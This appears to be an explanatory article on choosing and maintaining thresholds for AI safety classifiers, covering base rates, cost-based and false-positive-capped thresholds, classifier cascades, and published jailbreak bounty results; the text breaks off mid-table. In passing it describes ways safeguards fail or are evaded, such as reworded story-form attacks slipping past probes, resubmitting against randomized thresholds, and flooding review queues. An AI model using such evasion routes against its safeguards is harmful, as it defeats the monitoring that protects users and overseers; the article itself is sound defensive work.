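# Setting and maintaining safety classifier thresholds on live traffic when attackers adapt

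## What a threshold does and why live traffic is a poor teacher

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely it is that text going into or coming out of an AI model is harmful, and gives riskier text a higher score. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants use classifiers because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Someone has to pick a threshold, and the system acts on every request or response whose score reaches it. Much of the difficulty in running a classifier is choosing a good threshold and finding out later whether it is still right.

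### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the response alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a third arrangement, built at Anthropic, called the exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the response together with the request as the model writes. This helps because a response that looks harmless alone can look harmful next to the request. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the pair of separate classifiers it replaced.

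Many classifiers are language models, but some are much smaller. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, which are small models trained on the internal activations of the model they protect. The protected model computes those activations anyway, so a probe needs almost no extra compute. Some systems chain a classifier that uses little compute to one that uses more, with a threshold at each stage.

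A score at or above the threshold is a flag, and what happens next is a separate decision. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists adding instructions that steer the model's reply, stopping the reply entirely, and warning or terminating accounts with a pattern of violations. A block means refusing the flagged request or stopping the response, and a fallback means sending the request to a weaker model. The example below treats every flag as a block to keep the arithmetic simple.

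### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, or harmful share of all traffic, is 1 in 10,000. The service's filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the benign ones.

Every request falls into one of four groups. The filter flags 900 harmful requests (true positives) and misses 100 (false negatives). Of the 9,999,000 benign requests, it flags about 5,000 (false positives) and passes about 9,994,000 (true negatives). Recall is the share of harmful traffic that the filter flags, here 90%, and the remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign traffic that it flags, here 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged traffic that is harmful, here 900 out of about 5,900, or roughly 15%.

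So about 85% of the people this filter blocks did nothing wrong, even though it errs on only one benign request in 2,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a block costs them, and a low precision is not proof of a bad filter. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

Recall and FPR describe how the filter treats each kind of request. Precision also depends on how many of each kind arrive, and the operator does not control that. Here is the same filter at the same threshold, with the base rate ten times higher and ten times lower:

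| Base rate | Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | about 5,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the classic treatment in computer security, begins with a medical example. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few who are sick.

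Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If detection drops from 100% to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. If detection stays at 100% but the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. In the running example, perfect recall would likewise raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 26%.

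Axelsson worried mostly that human operators would stop believing an alarm that is usually false. When blocking is automatic, no operator reads the alarms, and the false ones block 5,000 ordinary users a day. Axelsson's concern applies again if a company asks people to review the flags.

### Moving the threshold, and two meanings of calibration

Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and recall. How much recall changes depends on the attacks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a sweep of thresholds for one filter on two sets of harmful prompts. As the threshold rose, the share of prompts that got an answer stayed low for AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, but climbed substantially for the unsafe prompts in XSTest, many of which had less extreme scores. A team that tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the threshold hardly mattered.

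"Calibration" has two meanings here. Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold so that a stated error rate holds on real traffic. For an FPR of 0.05%, the team sorts a large set of benign requests by score and puts the threshold where only the top 0.05% reach it. This requires only the order of the scores. Probability calibration means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are harmful.

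Raw scores are often unreliable as probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine open guard models, which are language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. The study grouped each model's predictions by stated confidence, measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The best model for classifying requests was off by 14.4 percentage points on average, and the best for responses by 11.4. The models were usually overconfident. Some poorly calibrated models still classified text well. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), a guard called WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.8%. A team can set a usable threshold on such scores as long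 as it doesn't treat them as probabilities.

Even a well-calibrated classifier's probabilities depend on the base rate of harmful text in the data. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.8 on that set means the odds are four to one that the text is harmful. If the classifier is then used on traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of about 4 to 9,999, or a probability of roughly 0.04%.

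### Why teams need live traffic

Test sets do not look like what users send, so they are an unreliable basis for setting a threshold, even though they are easier to work with than live traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation system, found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's own traffic. Real prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

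Prompt length alone can make a threshold unusable. One probe design that Kramár and colleagues tested but did not select flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 82% of benign coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Real conversations from another source are a better guide, but still a rough one. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The exchange classifier was therefore using well under half of its 0.1% allowance. A lower threshold would have stayed within the allowance and might have caught more attacks.

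Their final system flagged 0.05% of live queries over a month in shadow mode, where the classifier ran on real traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. That figure is a flag rate, which differs from an FPR because it also includes any harmful queries the system rightly caught. In the running example, an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to a flag rate of 0.059%.

None of this is specific to language models. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied, at least in part, on laboratory-only evaluation. They warn that a threshold chosen from test results may produce different error rates on real traffic because of that traffic's diversity.

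### Four reasons live traffic teaches badly

Labels are scarce. A label is a judgment, usually a person's, of whether a case was harmful. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%, so a reviewer reading at random would go through nearly 6,000 prompts, on average, to find one such threat. Misses are even harder to find. In the running example, the filter passed almost 10 million requests, of which 100 were harmful, or about one in 100,000. Reviewers can get a decent estimate of precision from a few hundred flagged requests, but a few hundred passed requests will almost certainly include no misses, so reviewing them reveals very little about recall.

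Benign traffic, harmful traffic and the base rate can also drift. The FPR depends only on the benign traffic and recall only on the harmful traffic, while precision depends on all three. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004), cites one user's mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. The content of spam changed too. In April 2003 many messages advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, but soon afterwards few of the words specific to that campaign still helped to predict spam. For an AI service, a feature that lets people paste in whole codebases could change benign traffic just as abruptly, and the effect on the FPR might resemble the long-prompt failure that Kramár and colleagues measured.

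When the system blocks a request, nobody sees how the model would have answered or what the user would have done with the answer. A team that learns only from the traffic it let through is using a sample that its own threshold has filtered.

An attacker who is refused also learns that one wording failed and can try another. Spammers responded to word filters by putting stray full stops in drug names and padding their messages with ordinary English words. When Anthropic switched on classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content for Claude Opus 4, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and would need to update its defences quickly. Recall measured on last month's attacks therefore tends to overstate how well the filter works now, because the attackers who matter most have changed their methods.

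### What carries over from spam and payment fraud

For decades, operators of spam filters and card-fraud systems have also had to turn scores into actions while their traffic drifts and their opponents adapt. Much of their practice applies to AI misuse, with two large exceptions.

One is the base rate. Spam can make up most of a mailbox. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts fraud at generally below 1% of transactions. The categories of AI misuse that Markov and colleagues measured were at least 25 times rarer than that 1% ceiling. With no change in its quality, the filter from the running example has a precision of 99.9% on a mailbox that is half spam, 90% on payments with 0.5% fraud, and 15% on the AI service.

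The bigger exception is what happens after a miss. When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient can recognize it as spam and report it. Filtering companies also plant decoy addresses, called spam traps, to collect a steady supply of new examples. Feedback on card fraud is slower. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works at a real payment company. Investigators check alerts by phoning cardholders, but can get through only a few a day. Other frauds surface when customers dispute a charge, and a successful dispute typically ends in a chargeback, which reverses the payment. After a set period, perhaps a month, the company treats every undisputed payment as genuine. Some of those labels are wrong because cardholders overlook fraudulent charges, and payments stopped by the company's blocking rules never reach the classifier. Still,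 nearly every payment that went through ends up with a label.

AI misuse has no equivalent of the cardholder who reports a fraudulent charge. The person who receives a harmful answer usually wanted it and has no reason to complain. If harm follows, it happens elsewhere, possibly much later, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. The operator therefore has to search for misuse. Anthropic's safeguards team groups conversations into topic clusters, compares account activity with typical patterns, and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of abuse that its classifiers missed. These methods find cases, but they don't label every request that got through. In payments, a month without a complaint from the cardholder is enough to label a charge legitimate. In the running example, the operator may never hear about any of the 100 harmful requests that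 get past the filter each day.

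## Choosing the error target and the action at each score

Before a team can set a threshold, it has to decide which errors it is willing to make. It can assign a weight to each kind of error and minimize the weighted total. It can cap the false positive rate and catch as much harm as possible under the cap. Or it can flag only as many cases as its reviewers have time to read. With a single score, these methods all rank requests the same way and differ only in where they set the threshold.

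### Pricing the errors

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of wrongly blocking a benign request, and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so that costs *p* × C_FN on average. Blocking is at least as cheap when

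(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the operator should block when

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong block costs $1 and a miss costs $99, the threshold is a 1% chance that the request is harmful. Of every 100 people whose requests score exactly 1%, 99 are innocent, and blocking all 100 costs $99, the same as letting them all through.

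The rule comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which also covers costs that vary from case to case. In its credit card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 3.8%, but a $50 payment only once it reaches 23%. By the same logic, an AI service should block suspected weapons requests at a lower probability than suspected spam.

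The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and most guard models' scores are poorly calibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This only requires the scores to rank cases correctly. The best cut-off score changes with the base rate, because the probability of an attack at any given score does too. If attacks become ten times as common, an operator who blocks at a 1% probability of attack should start blocking at the score that used to correspond to a 0.1% probability.

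C_FN, the cost of a miss, is the bigger problem. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, point out that experts often cannot supply the costs, and that assigning them can be "difficult or immoral". A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, but a missed request for help with a weapon might lead to nothing or to a catastrophe, and nobody has the data to estimate the average cost. When misses cost far more than wrong blocks, the threshold is roughly C_FP / C_FN, so a tenfold error in the estimate of C_FN makes the threshold wrong by the same factor.

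In the running example, the filter misses 100 harmful requests a day. If each miss costs $100,000, the misses cost $10 million a day. Refusing all 10 million requests, at $1 for each benign one, would cost about the same. The choice between closing the service and leaving the filter alone would therefore depend on whether a miss costs slightly more or slightly less than $100,000, and nobody can estimate the expected harm of a leaked answer that precisely.

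Feng and colleagues mention one convention for unknown costs, which is to set the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common to rare cases. In the running example, a miss would then cost 9,999 times as much as a wrong block, and the threshold would equal the base rate of 1 in 10,000. The operator would have to block every request even slightly more suspicious than average. A threshold set this way does not depend on how much harm a miss does.

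The cost rule is more useful in reverse, for working out how a threshold weighs misses against wrong blocks. A team can choose a threshold by some other method, then have reviewers label requests that score just above it. If 2% of those are harmful, the team is treating one miss as equal to 49 wrong blocks. If the people responsible for the service think a miss is much worse than that, the threshold is too high.

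### Capping false positives

A team can fix the highest FPR it will accept and then look for the highest recall within that limit. This way, it doesn't have to put a number on how bad each kind of error is. The approach is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains that in their method of hypothesis testing, the user fixes the rate of one error and minimizes the other.

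With one classifier and one threshold, choose the lowest threshold that stays within the cap, but a system with several thresholds needs a search. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set one threshold for an input classifier and another for an output classifier. They tried combinations of the two and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the FPR on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The FPR on single-turn WildChat prompts could be at most 5%.

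The right cap on the false positive rate (FPR) depends on traffic volume. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives 5% as an example of a typical small limit. On the running service, a 5% FPR would wrongly block 500,000 requests a day, and only 0.2% of flags would be correct even with perfect recall. It is easier to set the cap from the number of wrong blocks the company can tolerate. If that is 5,000 a day, the cap is 0.05%.

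A team can check an FPR cap against benign traffic, which is plentiful, though estimating the rate from a sample takes some care. However, the cap doesn't limit misses. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and one that catches 30% can both have an FPR of 0.05%. If attackers find a new method and recall falls from 90% to 45%, the service misses 550 harmful requests a day instead of 100, but its FPR doesn't change and its total flags fall by only about 8%.

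A team could instead cap the miss rate and minimize false positives. Feng and colleagues set up the problem this way, limiting errors in the rare class. But checking that limit requires many labelled attacks that resemble future ones.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also notes that the uncapped error rate can be large, and proposes leaving some cases undecided so that both error rates can be low among the rest. An AI service can't leave a user waiting indefinitely, but it can send an ambiguous request to a better classifier or give it a milder response than a block.

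### Fitting flags to reviewers

If people have to read the flags, their time also limits how many the filter can raise. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit as a maximum for true positives plus false positives. Its main example is hospital alarms, and it also requires a minimum precision because, as Axelsson worried, people may ignore alarms. It cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alarms should be genuine. The filter in our running example has a precision of 15%. To reach 28.5% while still catching 900 harmful requests a day, it would have to reduce false positives from about 5,000 to about 2,260.

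*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes that an analyst typically needs six minutes per case. At that pace, the running filter's 5,900 daily flags would take 590 hours, or about 74 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. *PixSim* instead starts with five analysts and tunes the alert threshold until the alerts would fill their time.

Setting the threshold by review capacity makes safety depend on staffing. If half the reviewers leave, the threshold has to rise, and the system lets through requests it would have flagged a week earlier. A surge in attacks has a similar effect. Suppose the service can review 5,900 flags a day and daily harmful requests rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The old threshold would produce about 14,000 flags, so the team would have to raise it or leave about 8,100 flags unread.

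Keeping the threshold fixed does not solve the problem, because the queue overflows. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) reports that banks' systems can drop alerts amounting to well over 30% of capacity in busy periods, including alerts about real fraud. Timing alone may determine which alerts they lose. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed an intrusion detector's scores with a limit of ten alerts and found that the limit discarded both alerts about a known attack, because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit recovered them. Both alerts concerned a single episode, and on another dataset the ten-alert limit kept both attack campaigns, so the result shows a risk but not how often it occurs. But an attacker who knew about such a limit could fill the queue on purpose.

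Better allocation of cases among reviewers helps somewhat. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a system that predicts where each analyst is likely to make mistakes, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut that cost by an average of 8.4%. Reviewer capacity is a sensible basis for deciding how many cases to send to people, but a poor one for setting a blocking threshold, because an automatic block takes no reviewer's time.

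### Several thresholds on one score

A team does not have to choose between blocking a request and ignoring it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) describes a common arrangement on social platforms, which estimate how harmful a post is and compare that estimate with one threshold for removal and another for human review. An AI service can have more steps:

| Action | What a wrong flag costs | What should set the threshold |
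|---|---|---|
| Log the request | Storage and some privacy | Storage, and reviewers' time if people read the logs |
| Escalate it to a better classifier | Computing power and perhaps a short delay | The computing budget and the recall the team needs |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A worse answer | A loose cap on the FPR |
| Block | No answer | A strict cap on the FPR |

The thresholds rise from the top of the table to the bottom because the cost of being wrong rises. Operators can also use the cost rule to value a middle option. Suppose again that a wrong block costs $1 and a miss $99, and that a fallback costs a benign user only 20 cents and prevents 80% of the harm. For a request with a 1% chance of being harmful, blocking and passing both cost 99 cents on average, while the fallback costs about 40 cents. The fallback is the cheapest action when the chance of harm is between about 0.25%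 and 3.9%. It therefore lets the operator respond to more of the suspicious requests while blocking fewer people.

Logging should start well below the blocking threshold, in the grey zone. If the classifier ranks requests at all well, a reviewer will find misses there far more often than in the rest of the unblocked traffic.

### Why a first stage can over-flag

A lightweight classifier can make many more false positives if it escalates requests instead of blocking them. Suppose the running example's service puts a lightweight first stage before a second stage that uses more compute. The first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. It would be unusable as a blocker because it would refuse half a million benign requests a day. If it escalates the requests it flags, the second stage receives about 501,000 a day, of which 990 are harmful.

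The base rate at the second stage is then much higher, about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the second stage catches 91% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones, the whole system catches about 900 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 5,000 benign ones. This matches the original filter's results, but the expensive classifier runs on only 5% of the traffic. If the first stage uses 1% as much compute per request, the whole system uses about 6% of the compute needed to run the expensive classifier on everything.

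The second stage receives only the requests that the first stage escalates, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. The team should also measure the second stage on escalated cases, because the two classifiers may well miss the same attacks, and benign requests that the first stage flagged are harder to recognize as benign than average ones.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

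Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their classifiers on synthetic examples. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate requests and answers of each kind. The system pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway.

"Constitutional Classifiers", a paper from Anthropic, describes a prototype whose thresholds were set to favour catching attacks. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. One apparent success was due to a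 bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The low refusal figure comes from a later version than the one people attacked for those 3,000 hours. The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Its often-quoted refusal figure of 0.38% is the percentage-point increase over the same model without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement of the system that this difference was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the full range of weapons content, the FPR on production traffic was about 1.74%. In a week-long public challenge on chemical weapons in February 2025, participants spent about 3,700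 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues built the 2026 successor in steps. After the exchange classifier, they tried a cascade of two language-model classifiers with a different target for each stage. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which is a recall target, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone, which is a cap on false positives. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute.

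In the final system, a probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, screens traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Keeping the probe in the average improved detection because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system flags 0.05% of traffic, which is fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges.

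| System | Traffic escalated | Production traffic flagged | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt earlier design | none | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | none | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two language-model stages | about 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

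Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the two figures are not really comparable. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations with a filter for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a broader filter flagged in shadow mode. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt earlier design, which flagged 0.073%, and the final system flags more than either of the two immediately before it. The reduction in computation is much clearer, and Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

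The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one. At the previous cascade's discovery rate, the same number of attempts would have found 1.7 on average, so the two systems may be equally robust. Even at the earlier design's higher rate, the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%, if discoveries are independent. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

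### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system sets two thresholds on the probe's score, passing anything at or below the lower one and flagging anything at or above the upper one. A prompted language model classifies the requests in between. The probe can therefore flag a high-scoring request alone, whereas in Anthropic's design every suspicious exchange gets a second check.

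To choose a threshold for the probe alone, the team minimized a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on benign security questions that resemble attacks. These weights apply to rates, not individual cases. In the running example, one wrong block changes the FPR by about 1 in 10 million and one miss changes the miss rate by 1 in 1,000, so a single miss counts as much as about 1,000 wrong blocks, even though false positives on ordinary traffic have ten times the weight of misses.

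Small changes in the weights had large effects. The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but abandoned that setting because too many attacks got through. For the probe they selected, raising the weight from 1 to 5 cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. On the live service, a false positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 70,000 wrong blocks a day.

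Adding the language model lowered the overall error below that of either part alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. According to the paper's main figure, the model decided about 8% of cases, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The paper also considers choosing at random between pairs of thresholds, which would let an operator match a computing budget exactly. It warns that an attacker could exploit the randomness by resubmitting a request until it got through.

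Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other research arguing that doing so may be impossible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 8.6% of the plain versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone as a classifier, missed 21%.

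## Setting the threshold from benign traffic

Because the FPR depends only on benign traffic, a team that caps its false positives can set its threshold without any examples of attacks. It needs attacks only to measure its recall at that FPR. The attacks in a training set reflect what attackers used to do, which Cisco, a developer of detectors for attacks on AI systems, gives as another reason to calibrate on benign traffic alone.

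### From benign scores to a threshold

The team draws a random sample of recent benign requests and ranks them by score. If the false positive rate (FPR) is capped at 0.05%, the threshold can flag 64 requests in a sample of 128,000, so the team sets it at the 64th-highest score. The team then works out how far the true FPR could be from 0.05% by chance. It also counts how many benign requests the threshold flags in a later week, because the threshold was set to flag 64 in the first sample and that sample can't test it.

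The sample size depends on how much error the team can accept. Suppose a fixed threshold has a true FPR of *p*. Each of *n* benign requests either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so the measured share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the interval's half-width is about 2√(*p*/*n*). If the team wants that to be a fraction *r* of the target, then

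2√(*p*/*n*) = *r p*, which gives *n* = 4/(*r*²*p*)

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) derives this planning rule. In the running example, estimating an FPR of 0.05% to within 25% takes 4/(0.0625 × 0.0005) = 128,000 benign requests. The interval then runs from 0.0375% to 0.0625%, or about 3,750 to 6,250 wrong blocks a day.

| Target FPR | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
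|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05% | 32,000 | 128,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

In every row, the expected number of benign requests above the threshold is 16, 64 or 400, and that number determines the precision. A sample of 10,000 has 100 requests above a 1% threshold, which is plenty, but only five above a 0.05% threshold.

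The running service receives 128,000 requests in about 18 minutes. A sample taken over only 18 minutes would mostly represent the people awake at that time, so the team should spread the sampling over at least a week. For the later check, the team can take another 128,000 benign requests and again expect about 64 flags. Chance affects both samples, so a count from about 41 to 87 is consistent with no change. A count of 100 would suggest that benign traffic has changed or that attacks have got into the sample.

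Some classifiers can't meet a precise target for false positive rate (FPR) because too many of their scores are nearly identical. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports this problem in gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model whose scores cluster just below 1. The threshold for a 1% FPR was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next. Thresholds meant to give FPRs of 5% and 10% gave 4.0% and 7.2%.

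### Limiting the chance of exceeding the cap

A threshold at the 64th-highest score has a true FPR above the cap about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li showed this in their Neyman-Pearson paper by simulating 1,000 datasets. They picked each threshold so that the measured FPR was at most 5%, which they use as a typical limit. Only about half the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

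Their remedy is to choose a slightly stricter score. Sort *n* benign scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold at the *k*-th. The chance that the true FPR exceeds a cap α is then at most

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. Each sampled score has probability 1 − α of falling below the score that cuts off exactly the top α of all benign traffic. The threshold is too low only if at least *k* of the sampled scores fall below that point, and *v*(*k*) is the probability that this happens. The team picks the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most δ, its maximum acceptable chance of exceeding the cap.

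With 128,000 benign requests, an FPR cap of 0.05% and δ of 5%, the threshold moves from the 64th-highest score to the 51st-highest. The expected FPR drops to about 0.04%, and the filter loses some recall. A larger sample reduces this loss because it needs a smaller safety margin, which is only about 2% of the cap with a full day's benign traffic.

The method also needs a minimum sample size. Even the highest score in the sample is a safe enough threshold only if (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ, so *n* must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). The minimum is 59 requests when α and δ are both 5%, and 5,990 for the running example's cap. A team with only 5,990 requests would have to use the highest score as its threshold, and its FPR would average about 0.017%, a third of the cap.

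*ConformalGuard* (2026) uses a related method, conformal calibration, to set thresholds for language-model classifiers before any labels from deployment exist. For each new request, the method counts how many of the *n* benign scores are at least as high as the request's score, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. It flags the request if the result is at most α. This keeps the FPR within the cap on average over possible samples, whereas the method of Tong, Feng and Li limits the chance that a particular sample leads to a bad threshold. Both guarantees fail if future benign requests differ from the sample.

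### A score scale that survives retraining

Companies retrain classifiers to keep up with attacks, and a new model may distribute its scores differently. A threshold of 0.8 that flagged 1 in 1,000 benign requests could flag 1 in 200 after an update, and every customer using that threshold would see five times as many benign requests blocked.

The method that Berlin developed at Cisco converts raw scores to a scale on which each value always stands for the same FPR:

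| Converted score | Target FPR |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |

Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the FPR, so the running example's 0.05% corresponds to a score of about 0.56. For each new model, the team scores a benign sample, estimates the FPR at each score, and fits a conversion that preserves the order of the scores. The team ships the conversion with the model so customers can keep their old thresholds. A customer can, for example, log at 0.10, raise an alert at 0.30 and block at 0.50. Cisco warns that a policy combining several detectors needs its own measurement. Two detectors that each flag 0.1% of benign traffic could together flag up to 0.2%.

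Berlin tested the method on a public set of European card payments, using 59,706 legitimate payments to fit the conversion and another 139,315 to check it. Targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1% gave FPRs of 10.053%, 1.023% and 0.1005%, all within 2.3% of the target. The 0.01% target gave 0.0093%, about 7% too low.

Those errors are smaller than the planning rule implies. Under that rule, 59,706 payments are enough to estimate an FPR of 0.01% only to within about 80%. The 0.0093% figure is based on 13 flagged payments and has a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%, so the close match was partly luck. The data were card payments rather than AI traffic, and both sets came from a single random split. The test used one detector and never retrained it, so only the method's design supports the claim that scores keep their meaning across model versions.

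### Curated prompts give the wrong threshold

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when calibration prompts don't come from real users. They studied detectors that read the internal signals of four open chat models. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with reference sets of benign and malicious prompts at successive layers of the model. The team set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, the FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

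They then recalibrated on about 1,000 real prompts. The table gives results for MTK, including the six attack families with 500 test prompts on every model:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on real prompts, curated threshold | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
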